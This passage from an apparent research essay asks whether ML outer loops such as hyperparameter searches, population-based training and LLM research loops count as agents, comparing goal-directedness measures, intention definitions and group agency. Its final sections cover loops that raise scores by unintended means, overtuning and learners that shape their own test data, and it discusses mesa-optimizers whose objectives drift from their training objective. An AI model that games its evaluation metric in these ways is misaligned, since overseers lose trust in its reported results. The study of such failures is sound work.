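|---|---|---|
| Optimal, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, two goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, three goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10 per cent of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 50 per cent of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 90 per cent of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

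A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The second column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and the network could find a reward for those squares alone. The same happens in the running example if finishing in the top four of eight counts as success. A loop that always succeeded would get only 1 bit for that goal, but if it always returned the best candidate, it would get 3 bits for the narrower goal of returning the best one.

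A small amount of randomness reduced MEG for the actual reward from at least 16.8 to 2.4. This is probably because random moves lead over the cliff as readily as anywhere else, whereas an imperfect agent pursuing the reward would go over it less often. The network could fit the behaviour better with a different reward. Its results are lower bounds because training may not find the best fit, and in the first row its result was below the one for the actual reward.

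### Good results from random search

A loop can return an excellent model without directing its experiments. If a random search tries 60 settings and keeps the best, the probability that at least one is among the top 5 per cent of all settings is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The search's proposals have a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of zero, and only the final choice is directed at the score. Showing that a loop's proposals are also directed at the score requires comparing them with random proposals from the same space.

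*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) compares a loop with random search, which it credits Bergstra and Bengio (2012) with establishing as an effective method and the natural baseline. In the loop, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tuned the training of a small network that steers a spacecraft to a target. Over 57 experiments, the average distance from the target at the end of the flight fell from about 16 metres to 0.094 metres. The best of 60 random trials reached 0.635 metres. Luck with the random seed doesn't explain the loop's result, because the more reproducible of its two leading designs averaged 0.101 metres over ten new seeds. However, the random trials sampled shorter training runs than the one the loop ended up with, and Jain and Linares call the comparison suggestive rather than decisive.

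The gap was wider on a second task, in which the spacecraft had to fly around a forbidden zone before docking. None of 24 random trials produced a usable network, while the loop's chosen design worked with all ten new seeds. More than half of the random trials switched off a safety filter, and all of those entered the zone. The rest stayed out but never learned to dock. The loop started with the filter on and left it on in all 23 experiments. Each correct on-or-off choice can add up to 1 bit of MEG, so leaving this default unchanged could have contributed up to 23 bits.

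Jain and Linares then undid the loop's changes one at a time. On the docking task, only two changes, more example flights and longer training, mattered individually, and a version with just those two still met the target. A fixed rule to use more data and train for longer might therefore have done nearly as well. Random search is too weak a baseline to rule this out, so a fair test of a language model's contribution also needs a comparison with such a rule.

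The loop ran in a "blind mode", which withheld the target and the baseline result and reduced the history to settings and scores. This prevented the model from copying an answer from its brief, but the model could still use whatever it had learned in training about sensible learning rates. A loop that recalled a good setting could therefore get the same MEG as one that worked it out from the scores. The loop also ran only once on each task, so we don't know how much its results would vary between runs.

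### Measures that leave out the goal or allow for ability

MEG needs a candidate goal, or at least a set of them. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't name one. They ask how much more likely a policy is if someone drew a reward function at random and then found a near-optimal policy for it than if someone drew the policy itself at random:

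G(π) = P(π | random reward, then near-optimal policy) / P(π | random policy)

In a second version, most states carry almost no reward, which favours policies that plan ahead. Because the ratio is hard to calculate directly, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate it. They generated 10,000 decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, then found optimal policies for half and gave the other half random ones. Optimal policies tended to keep moving, so how often a policy stayed in the same state was the best clue to whether it was optimal or random.

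This measure fails on the running example. Each problem is a separate choice among eight candidates, and for a randomly drawn reward every candidate is equally likely to be the best. Every sequence of choices is therefore equally likely under both procedures, so G is 1 for the loop, for the one-line rule and for random choice. The measure works only when decisions affect which options are available later, as they do when a loop builds each script on the last.

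Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with a loss that counted one random token per text, ten tokens or all of them. They used fewer counted tokens as a stand-in for sparser rewards. A classifier applied to the model's internal activations correctly ordered the three versions by sparsity, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the training method detectably affects the activations, but it is far from showing that the one-token model is more goal-directed.

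Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that most measures, MEG included, confuse goal-directedness with ability. They define it as the share of its own ability that a system applies to the goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the system's abilities − random result)

For the running example, the random result is 0.125 and the actual result is 0.9. If the loop could have trained all eight candidates to the end, the best possible result is 1 and GD is 0.775/0.875, or 0.89. If its computing budget allowed no more than early stopping, the best possible result may be 0.9, and GD is 1. MEG also depends on what the observer assumes, in this case about what the loop can see. The value of 2.25 bits comes from treating the best candidate as visible, like the cheese. If the observer counts only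 the scores that the loop measured, and the top survivor is always the most likely winner given those scores, MEG is the full 3 bits.

Everitt and colleagues estimate ability by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. They asked eight language models to build towers from three to five blocks, whose heights the models could measure only with noise. Every model measured each block fewer times when this was a step in a larger task than when estimating the height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the individual results are old. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable.

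The natural counterpart in a research loop is whether the model repeats a noisy experiment before relying on the result. In the docking task, the design with the best single score, 0.33, averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds, while a wider network averaged 0.38. The lack of repeats can't be attributed to the model, because the software rejected any configuration the loop had already tried. To calculate GD for a research loop, one would have to separate the model's own omissions from what the software prevents.

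*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square and compared each move with the best one. The model chose worse moves on larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The researchers could also decode a rough map of the model's position and the goal from its activations, and its moves broadly fitted that map. An experimenter could similarly offer a research loop a setting that usually helps but has no effect on the particular task, and see how often the model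 tries it.

Another recent proposal, a test by Chiappetta and Mahari described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), would distinguish the one-line rule from a language model. It grades whether a system forms a stable goal and keeps it when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. The one-line rule would presumably get the lowest grade, which is for purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal. The measure in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) depends instead on how much a system's state and action together reveal about what happens next. Its formula contains no goal, so a rule that always returns the worst candidate could score as high as one that always returns the best.

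### Is there an objective value?

The philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying quantity in the system. Their case rests largely on variations of the mouse example, and these variations affect outer loops to very different degrees.

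In three of the variations, the choice makes no difference because the grid has no cheese, an immovable stone replaces the mouse, or a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random behaviour then looks the same as optimal behaviour. The equivalent for an outer loop is a tuning problem on which all eight candidates tie. MEG is zero there for every loop, as it should be if MEG measures evidence, because such a problem provides none. If half the problems were ties, the running example's average would fall to 1.125 bits. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible value in such a case, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true, but it only means one should test loops on problems where the choice matters.

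It is harder to tell how specific the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An outer loop might likewise pursue a high score on one held-out dataset, a high score on any similar data, or a model that works well for users. If the setting the loop returns is also the best for users on 70 per cent of problems, MEG for the users' outcome is about 1.28 bits, even though the loop would not respond to a change in that outcome if the score stayed the same. If the score and the users' outcome always favoured the same setting, no record of choices could show which of the two goals the loop was pursuing. An intervention could show this, but only if someone had thought of both goals.

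Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that decide at the same time while watching each other. The causal graph then contains a cycle, and methods that can handle cycles soon require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows. A loop with a fixed evaluation program doesn't have this problem. The four copies of Claude in Athanor mostly avoid it too, because each reads the others' finished results, so influence runs forward in time. A composite system is closer to the two mice. If designers change the metric because they expect the loop to exploit it, and the language model predicts their reaction, each side's choice depends on a prediction of the other's.

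Rajcic and Søgaard's remaining objections concern the search for goals inside a system. They object that different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. The second objection clearly applies to model-based search, which contains a rule for raising a number but nothing that specifies what the number measures. To test the first, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned. They did no better than chance, but they used raw weights, which can differ greatly between networks that do the same thing. Xu and Rivera had more success using activations instead, as did Arghal and colleagues.

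*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the general worry by pointing out that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Two people who agree on the options, the utility and the record will both get 2.25 bits for the running example, and can check each other's work. The loop doesn't force them to agree on those choices, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there is no single value. They don't reject the measures, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures where they fit. The measures fit outer loops that choose from a fixed list unusually well, since the code already specifies the options and the score.

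### What it would take to measure a real loop

A log of experiments isn't enough to calculate MEG, because the formula also requires the expected utility of the options that the loop didn't choose. Someone has to train the models for those options too. The value of each option also includes what it makes possible in later experiments. If the loop chooses one of eight settings in each of ten experiments, there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible sequences.

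Precomputed search benchmarks would remove most of this computation. Such a benchmark is a table with the score of every setting in a small space, so looking up a score replaces a training run. The billion sequences in the example need only eight training runs, or eighty if each setting gets ten random seeds. This works only for small spaces. The spacecraft loop had ten parameters to adjust on its first task, and with five values for each, the table would need almost ten million entries. At a minute per run, filling it would take one machine more than 18 years.

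A single table also makes exploration look aimless. An agent that knew the whole table would choose the best setting in its first experiment, while a loop might spend five experiments finding out which settings work. To judge those experiments fairly, the observer has to work out what a well-informed agent would expect from the scores seen so far, which requires tables for many similar tasks. MEG's definition covers decisions with incomplete information, but the algorithms MacDermott and colleagues provide are for problems in which the system sees the full state.

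With enough tables, measuring a language model's proposals would take fairly little compute. An experimenter could stop many runs partway, show the model each log with a menu of eight possible next experiments, and ask for its choice a hundred times. If the model picked the most valuable experiment half the time and otherwise chose evenly among the other seven, it would score about 0.6 bits per decision. The experimenter could give the same menus to a random proposer and a simple hill climber.

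However, the menu stops the model from writing new code. Without a menu, the set of possible edits has no natural limit, so log N has no definite value. One could group the edits into categories, as Jain and Linares did when they made the model label each proposal as a change to the data, the optimiser, the architecture and so on. Their six categories would give a maximum of 2.6 bits. But "change the architecture" has no expected score until someone specifies which change, and a good researcher's skill may lie mostly in choosing it.

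## Where the agent's boundary lies: the search rule, the whole loop or the people behind it

Applying any of the four criteria to a loop requires first deciding what counts as the system. In a model-based search, the system could be the formula that ranks the candidates, that formula together with the training code and the evaluation program, or all of these plus the people who chose the metric.

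Automation itself seems to favour the software. When a researcher chose her own experiments, she intended each of them. Now the experiments go on without her and look just as purposeful, so it is tempting to think that the intention has moved into the loop. Written out, the argument is:

1. Someone or something intends each experiment.
2. No person chose this experiment.
3. So the loop intends it.

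### Choosing without intending

Random search is a counterexample to the claim that someone or something intends each experiment. Suppose a random-number generator draws a learning rate of 0.0137, and the program trains a model at that rate. The engineer intended the program to draw from a certain range, but nobody intended 0.0137, and the generator doesn't intend anything.

A choice can depend on results without anyone intending it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the struggle for existence in effect "selects" which animals breed, much as breeders do. A breeder usually has some idea of the dog she wants, but natural selection involves no such goal. Population-based training works more like natural selection than breeding when it replaces worse models with copies of better ones, although people chose the score used to compare them.

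Restricting the premise to experiments chosen for a reason would assume what the argument was supposed to show, that a reason in a formula amounts to an intention. The model-based search's run at 0.03, for example, was chosen because the score there was still uncertain. Pacherie (2026) notes in *Agency* that philosophers have mostly modelled agency on intentional human action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds. The premise has the same problem, because it leaves no room for a process that selects without intending.

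Whether a person chose the experiment depends on the kind of loop. If an engineer writes a list of four learning rates to try, she chose all four runs, even if she is asleep when they start. In the other kinds of loop, no person picked the particular setting.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. The intention could belong to the language model inside the loop rather than to the whole loop, or, in a more general form, to the designers. Someone who installs a burglar alarm intends it to ring whenever anyone breaks in, without intending it to ring at 3.12 on Tuesday morning. Similarly, the designers of a model-based search intend it to train at whichever rate has the highest value under the formula. They didn't intend 0.03, because they didn't know it would be that rate. Their general intention, together with the scores, is enough to explain why the run looks purposeful.

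### A formal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention precisely enough to apply the definition to a loop. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even if he knew that he would.

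In the formal version, the agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy, π̂. Let Y be a set of variables that includes the outcome. The agent intended the outcome if

expected utility under π ≤ expected utility under π̂, with Y fixed at the values it would take under π

and if no smaller set of variables would do. The last condition keeps side effects out. Intentions can also vary with circumstances. A spy who wants enemy submarines to sail into a minefield intends them to go east if the mines are in the east, and west if they are in the west.

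Take the fixed search that tries four learning rates, and suppose that it keeps 0.01, which scores 88, while no other rate scores above 86. If we treat the score as the search's utility, we can check each outcome in turn:

- If the score were 88 whatever rate the search kept, another rate would be just as good, so the search intended the score.
- If the trained model were the same whatever rate it kept, the score would still be 88, so the search also intended the model, as a means.
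- If the model were guaranteed to give users the same share of correct answers, another rate would still score lower, so the search didn't intend the outcome for users.

These results fit a general rule that Ward and colleagues prove, which is that an agent can intend an outcome only if that outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. The evaluation program doesn't measure what happens to users, so the effect on them is a side effect for the loop, like Alice's car.

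The same outcome is the goal for the designers, who want the model to work for users. Suppose they are deciding whether to launch the loop. If someone gave them the winning setting, not launching would be just as good, so they intended that setting, even though they couldn't have named it beforehand. They are like the spy, who intends whichever direction leads to the mines. If they had instead been guaranteed a run at a losing setting, they would still have needed to launch the loop. By this definition, they didn't intend the losing runs, unless they could also have launched a shorter loop that skipped them.

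The calculation for the loop assumed that the score was its utility and that the loop had beliefs about what its choices cause. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that assumes neither. An observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. If every run scores 88, the four rates tie and the fixed search returns the first on its list, 0.1, instead of 0.01, so by this test it intended the score. But if the engineer had happened to list 0.01 first, the search would return 0.01 either way and would not count as intending the score.

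The order of a list should make no difference to what a system intends. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if a system maximises its utility after every intervention and sticks to its original policy only when that policy is strictly better. The reordered search doesn't meet the second condition, so the proof doesn't cover it. They also accept that, under the behavioural version, a very broad range of adaptive systems may count as having intentions. The program that seeds a random-number generator with the last digit of each score would probably count too, although it fails the causal definition of an agent.

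Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural version of the test on GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about aspirin, the model told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help. In another exchange, the model translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognise what the instructions were for, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

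An experimenter could similarly write in a research loop's log that the best possible score is now guaranteed. If the language model then stopped proposing changes, that would be some evidence that it had intended the score. But the model might have interpreted the entry as an instruction to stop.

The definition of intention can't fix the argument from automation, because it presupposes an agent with a policy and so can't show that a loop is an agent. If a loop is an agent, the definition can show what it intends. But it covers only a single decision, so a loop with a thousand trials has to count as one choice of policy, and the intention then belongs to the policy as a whole.

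### Four conditions and a choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that one can decide whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior choices about how to draw its boundary and what to count as a goal. They begin with four conditions that they draw largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*:

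- **Individuality:** the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
- **Source of action:** the system acts, and its environment doesn't merely push it around.
- **Normativity:** the system has goals or norms that regulate what it does.
- **Adaptivity:** the system adjusts its behaviour in light of those goals.

Abel and colleagues argue that each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person who holds a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. The boundary of an outer loop is at least as flexible, and moving it changes both what the supposed agent does and where its score comes from:

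| Boundary | What the system does | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Search rule only | Proposes the next setting | The environment |
| Whole loop | Trains models and returns one | A part of the system that people wrote |
| Composite system | Also changes the metric and decides how to use the model | The system's own members |

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to define its own boundary, so that observers aren't free to draw it wherever they like. They point out that we can call a table, a pen and a lamp a "workplace", but only our use for them holds them together. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A bacterium defines its own boundary by continually rebuilding its membrane and the chemistry inside it. Each of these processes depends on others that would stop without it.

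A running loop has a weaker version of this mutual dependence. Training needs a proposal, evaluation needs a trained model, and a model-based search needs scores to guide its next proposal. But the loop doesn't produce the parts that carry out these steps. The evaluation program would remain on the disk if everything else stopped, and in Athanor the operator keeps the machines running.

The requirement that a system be the source of its actions is easier to meet. Barandiaran and colleagues reject a definition in terms of energy, because a bird that glides on the wind is acting, although the wind does most of the work. They write S for the agent's state and E for the environment's. Each affects the other under a set of conditions Q, and at certain times the agent changes some of those conditions:

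Δp = H(S), where p belongs to Q

Someone who dives off a cliff changes p when she jumps, and gravity then pulls her down. Population-based training does much the same when it changes a learning rate partway through training and gradient descent continues at the new rate. A language model in a research loop mostly acts through other software. *Transforming Agency* (2024), which applies the same account to language models, makes the similar point that a model without a robotic body could not pick up an umbrella but could tell someone to bring one.

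Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that the change must come from the system as a whole, not from a central controller that follows a fixed norm. In a model-based search, the search rule is such a controller. Drawing the boundary around the search rule alone doesn't help, because the score then comes from outside the boundary.

### Can a metric from outside be the loop's own?

Most loops fail the condition of normativity, at least as Barandiaran and colleagues understand it. They state that a system which optimises "an externally fixed function" should not serve as a model of agency. Their test is whether success or failure matters to the system itself. A bacterium that fails to find sugar, for example, dies. If the language-model loop of Ning and colleagues had failed to improve its score in all 900 trials on Parameter Golf, the researchers would have been disappointed, but the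 failure wouldn't have threatened anything the loop needed to keep running.

The verdict is less clear if an operator shuts down loops that stop improving. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that some norms, such as social ones, come partly from outside, as long as the individual internalises them and is affected in some way by failing to meet them. For example, an employee can make her employer's sales target her own. A loop that proposed the same experiments whether or not a shutdown was likely would not have internalised the operator's norm.

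A language-model research loop already edits the training script, and engineers could let it edit the search rule too. The loop would then use different methods to improve its score, but the score that people wrote would still determine which edits survive.

Letting the loop rewrite its metric raises the question of what determines which new metrics it keeps. If a second score written by people does, the norm is still external, just one level up. If nothing does, the loop could give every model a score of 100, and it could no longer fail. Barandiaran and colleagues consider the possibility of failure essential to a norm. Planets can't fail to follow the law of gravity, so on their view planets aren't following a norm.

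A loop could come closer to being an agent if its survival depended on its metric. For example, a loop might sell its models to pay for its processors, and stop when the money ran out. If its metric gave high scores to models that nobody bought, revising the metric in response would help to keep the loop running. Barandiaran and colleagues don't limit agency to living things, so such a loop might qualify, especially if it also maintained its own software and hardware. Athanor instead depends on its operator.

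Abel and colleagues would object that even here an observer has to decide what counts as a meaningful goal. They point out that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Ruling out such goals requires an extra principle, such as simplicity or maximum entropy. They make the same argument about adaptivity. A rule that maps each input to an output adapts if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a change is adaptive only if it helps to maintain the system, and by that standard a loop that switches to a better learning rate hasn't adapted.

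The two papers therefore use similar conditions for nearly opposite purposes. Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument without a formal proof. It shows that more than one frame is available, but not that all frames are equally good. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive power might help. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often has to choose which events count as changes in p and which as ordinary interaction. They also call their definition minimal and don't expect it to fit every legitimate use of the word "agent". A loop that fails their definition can still meet the causal one.

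### The process and its products

Biologists face a similar choice when they describe evolution in terms of goals. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways to do so. According to Wilson's review of the book, type 1 thinking treats the products of natural selection as agents, as when we say that a cactus grows spines "in order to" survive. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as an agent. Okasha considers type 1 well founded in many cases but thinks type 2 often leads to confusion. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that type 2 probably does more harm than good because it suggests that natural selection has a goal. He notes, though, that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

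In machine learning, the outer loop is the process and the trained model is the product, so treating the loop as an agent is type 2 thinking. But Okasha's reasons for caution apply less strongly to a loop than to natural selection. He finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness, whereas an outer loop that always keeps its best-scoring model at least has an explicit score, and its best recorded score can never fall.

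In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) raises another objection to treating natural selection as an agent. He argues that "Mother Nature's beliefs" play no part in explaining evolution, because she simply does what she "desires" to do. The same is true of population-based training, which copies whatever scores best now. Predictions do matter a great deal in explaining a model-based search, because a different prediction for 0.03 could have led to a different experiment.

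Okasha also requires "unity of purpose". We can think of an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, normally its fitness. Some flowering plants fail this condition because they carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile. The sterility helps the genes spread but isn't a goal of the plant. Wilson objects that we could equally say the plant tolerates its sterility, and that people remain agents even though they have conflicting aims. He thinks unity of purpose is usually a matter of degree.

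If we extend the condition to loops, simple ones meet it well. Engineers chose every part of a model-based search to help find a high score within a budget. A language-model research loop makes proposals that look more like a researcher's, but its purpose is less unified because its language model acquired most of its habits in training for other purposes. The caution and the preference for familiar papers that Safdar and Saadeldin noticed may not serve the score at all.

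The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a process that searches for a good model a base optimizer, and calls the criterion it uses to select models the base objective. If the resulting model also performs optimization, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". Evolution, for example, is a base optimizer that produced brains, which are mesa-optimizers whose objectives don't always match the base objective.

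The distinction differs from Okasha's because it depends on what happens inside the product. A cactus can count as an agent in type 1 thinking without any internal search, but a neural network is a mesa-optimizer only if it carries out some kind of optimisation. A mesa-optimizer will tend to score well on the base objective because the base optimizer selected it for high scores, but its own objective depends entirely on its internal workings.

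In an outer loop, the roles of base optimizer and mesa-optimizer repeat at several levels. Gradient descent is the base optimizer for a single model's parameters, while the outer loop selects among whole training runs by validation score. If the task is to produce a chess program, the result could be a mesa-optimizer that searches for winning moves. In a research loop, the language model that proposes experiments is itself a product of earlier training. If it is a mesa-optimizer, its objective comes from that training and may differ from the validation score the loop selects for.

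### The composite system as a group agent

The composite system might have norms even if the loop on its own does not. The most influential philosophical account of such cases is Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), which defines an agent as a system that represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can act on both. This definition doesn't require a single brain, so a company or a court can qualify.

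They also argue that a group's views can't always be read off from those of its members. Suppose that three people run the loop that tunes an image classifier. They agree to replace the metric if the held-out photographs no longer resemble what users send and if new photographs are affordable. They vote as follows:

| | Photographs out of date? | New ones affordable? | Replace the metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
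| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but different majorities accept each condition and reject what follows from them. To act rationally as a group, the team could vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows. It would then replace the metric, although two of its three members oppose this. List and Pettit see results like this as a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right.

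The composite system also does better than the loop on several of the earlier tests. It can respond to users by changing the metric. A company that runs research loops hires people, buys processors and has to earn enough to continue, so its failures matter to it in roughly the way Barandiaran and colleagues require. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that only an approach like theirs, and not a definition based on intention, can establish autonomous agency in systems that contain humans but aren't human.

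However, the vote shows only that the team may be a group agent. The loop supplied scores but no judgments, so it may be the team's instrument, like Bohr's stick. An engineer who launches a loop alone hasn't formed a group in any ordinary sense. List's later article *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares AI systems with corporations and holds that both can be agents. On that view, a sufficiently capable loop could be both an agent and part of a larger one, depending on what it can represent and want rather than on who launched it.

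Okasha thinks that members' selfish interests usually undermine a group's unity of purpose, and that only groups that resemble a single organism, as some insect colonies do, are properly agents. A research team may not meet this condition, since one person may want a publication while another wants to release the model by a certain date. The creation-process argument also makes agents too easy to find, because if we include the people who made a thing, even a rock that a plumber cut to fit a pipe is part of an agent.

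Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, note that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than algorithmic ones and take less computation. That is a reason to use them, but it doesn't determine which level to apply them to. Wilson proposes a stricter rule for biology, which is to move from organisms to groups or genes only when the explanation requires it. For an outer loop, this rule gives different boundaries for different questions. The formula and the earlier scores fully explain why a search trained at 0.03 and not 0.003, so the explanation doesn't need to mention the company. But if the held-out data begin to include photographs taken at night, the explanation has to include the people who read the users' complaints, because the loop never receives the complaints.

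## Experiments on loops that raise their score by unintended means

Designers choose a validation score because better models usually score higher. But a loop can also raise the score without producing a better model, for example by picking a candidate that scored well by luck, influencing the data it will later be tested on, or breaking the rules of the task. If calling a loop an agent is useful, it should help predict when this will happen. A loop that pursues its score should use unintended means when they raise the score and stop using them when they no longer do.

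Selection alone would produce many of the same results as agency. Any process that keeps high scorers will accumulate whatever raises the score, even if no part of the process has a goal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly traces the failures of self-improving systems to their dependence on an evaluator, the mechanism that defines "better". An experiment counts as evidence of agency only if it finds something that selection doesn't explain equally well.

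### Selection without a plan

Suppose all eight candidates in a tuning problem are equally good and would score 85 on unlimited data. The held-out set is small, so measured scores vary around 85 with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the eight scores will average about 86.4, and the loop will report an improvement that doesn't exist. This does no harm if the candidates are equal, but if they differ, a lucky score can make the loop choose a worse candidate over a better one.

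Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. At each point in a search, the incumbent is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. They define overtuning as

(test error of the current incumbent) − (lowest test error of any incumbent so far)

where the test error comes from data that the search never used. To compare searches, they divide this by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent made over the first setting. If the first setting has a test error of 20 per cent, a later incumbent 15 per cent and the final one 16 per cent, overtuning is 1 point and relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the search ended with something worse than its first setting.

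Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning experiments. About 60 per cent of searches had no overtuning, 70 per cent had relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10 per cent had relative overtuning above 1. These figures exclude the 38.5 per cent of searches that barely improved on the first setting, because the ratio is unstable for them. Results differed greatly between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and more than 15 per cent had a relative value above 1.

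All these searches were random or used a fixed grid, so only the choice of incumbent depended on the scores. The causal-model definition counts the final choice of a fixed search as a decision whose utility is the validation score, so it correctly predicts that the choice will follow the score when score and quality diverge. The statistics of noisy measurements also predict this, as well as when it will happen less. In 14,400 random searches that Schneider and colleagues analysed in more detail, overtuning was rarer and smaller with larger datasets and with repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits of the data. It was more common in longer searches, but this effect levelled off.

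If pursuing the score causes unintended gains, a search that relies more on its earlier results might overtune more. Schneider and colleagues compared random search, which ignores earlier results, with two model-based searches, HEBO and SMAC3, which use them. The odds of any overtuning were about 9 per cent higher for HEBO and 21 per cent higher for SMAC3 than for random search, but where overtuning occurred, it was roughly a quarter smaller for both. HEBO's final settings also did slightly better on new data than random search's. One possible reason is that the statistical model smooths out some of the noise in the scores.

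### A learner that changes its own future data

Some of a system's choices affect the data it is later tested on. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its readers like or by making them more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines whether adding an outer loop makes a learner more likely to use the second method. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in a system's data that the system causes.

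They call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it, however much training it had, even though doing so would improve its performance. To test for this, they had a learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

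Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the inner loop to optimize only the present reward, so the learner should defect, and they counted defecting as passing the test.

Without an outer loop, the learners almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training to tune the learning rate, comparing learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, even though the reward function was unchanged and the inner loop still optimized only immediate reward.

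A similar result appeared in a prediction task. The program had to predict two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each was normally zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero next time. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the first, for a total of about 1.25. The program kept predicting zero when trained with gradient descent alone, but often predicted more than 0.5 for the second number when a large population and an outer loop were added.

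Population-based training can have this effect because it copies the parameters of successful learners as well as their settings. A learner that happens to have been cooperating starts its next round in a better position, so it tends to score well and be copied. Larger populations contain more such outliers, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy them.

The effect appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues consider five learners that all cooperate and each get a reward of 0. If one switches to defecting, it gets 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy gets 0.5, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector gets −0.5. By the table of rewards, if both keep defecting, each gets −0.5 in the following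 round while the three cooperators get 0, so the outer loop starts to replace defectors with cooperators.

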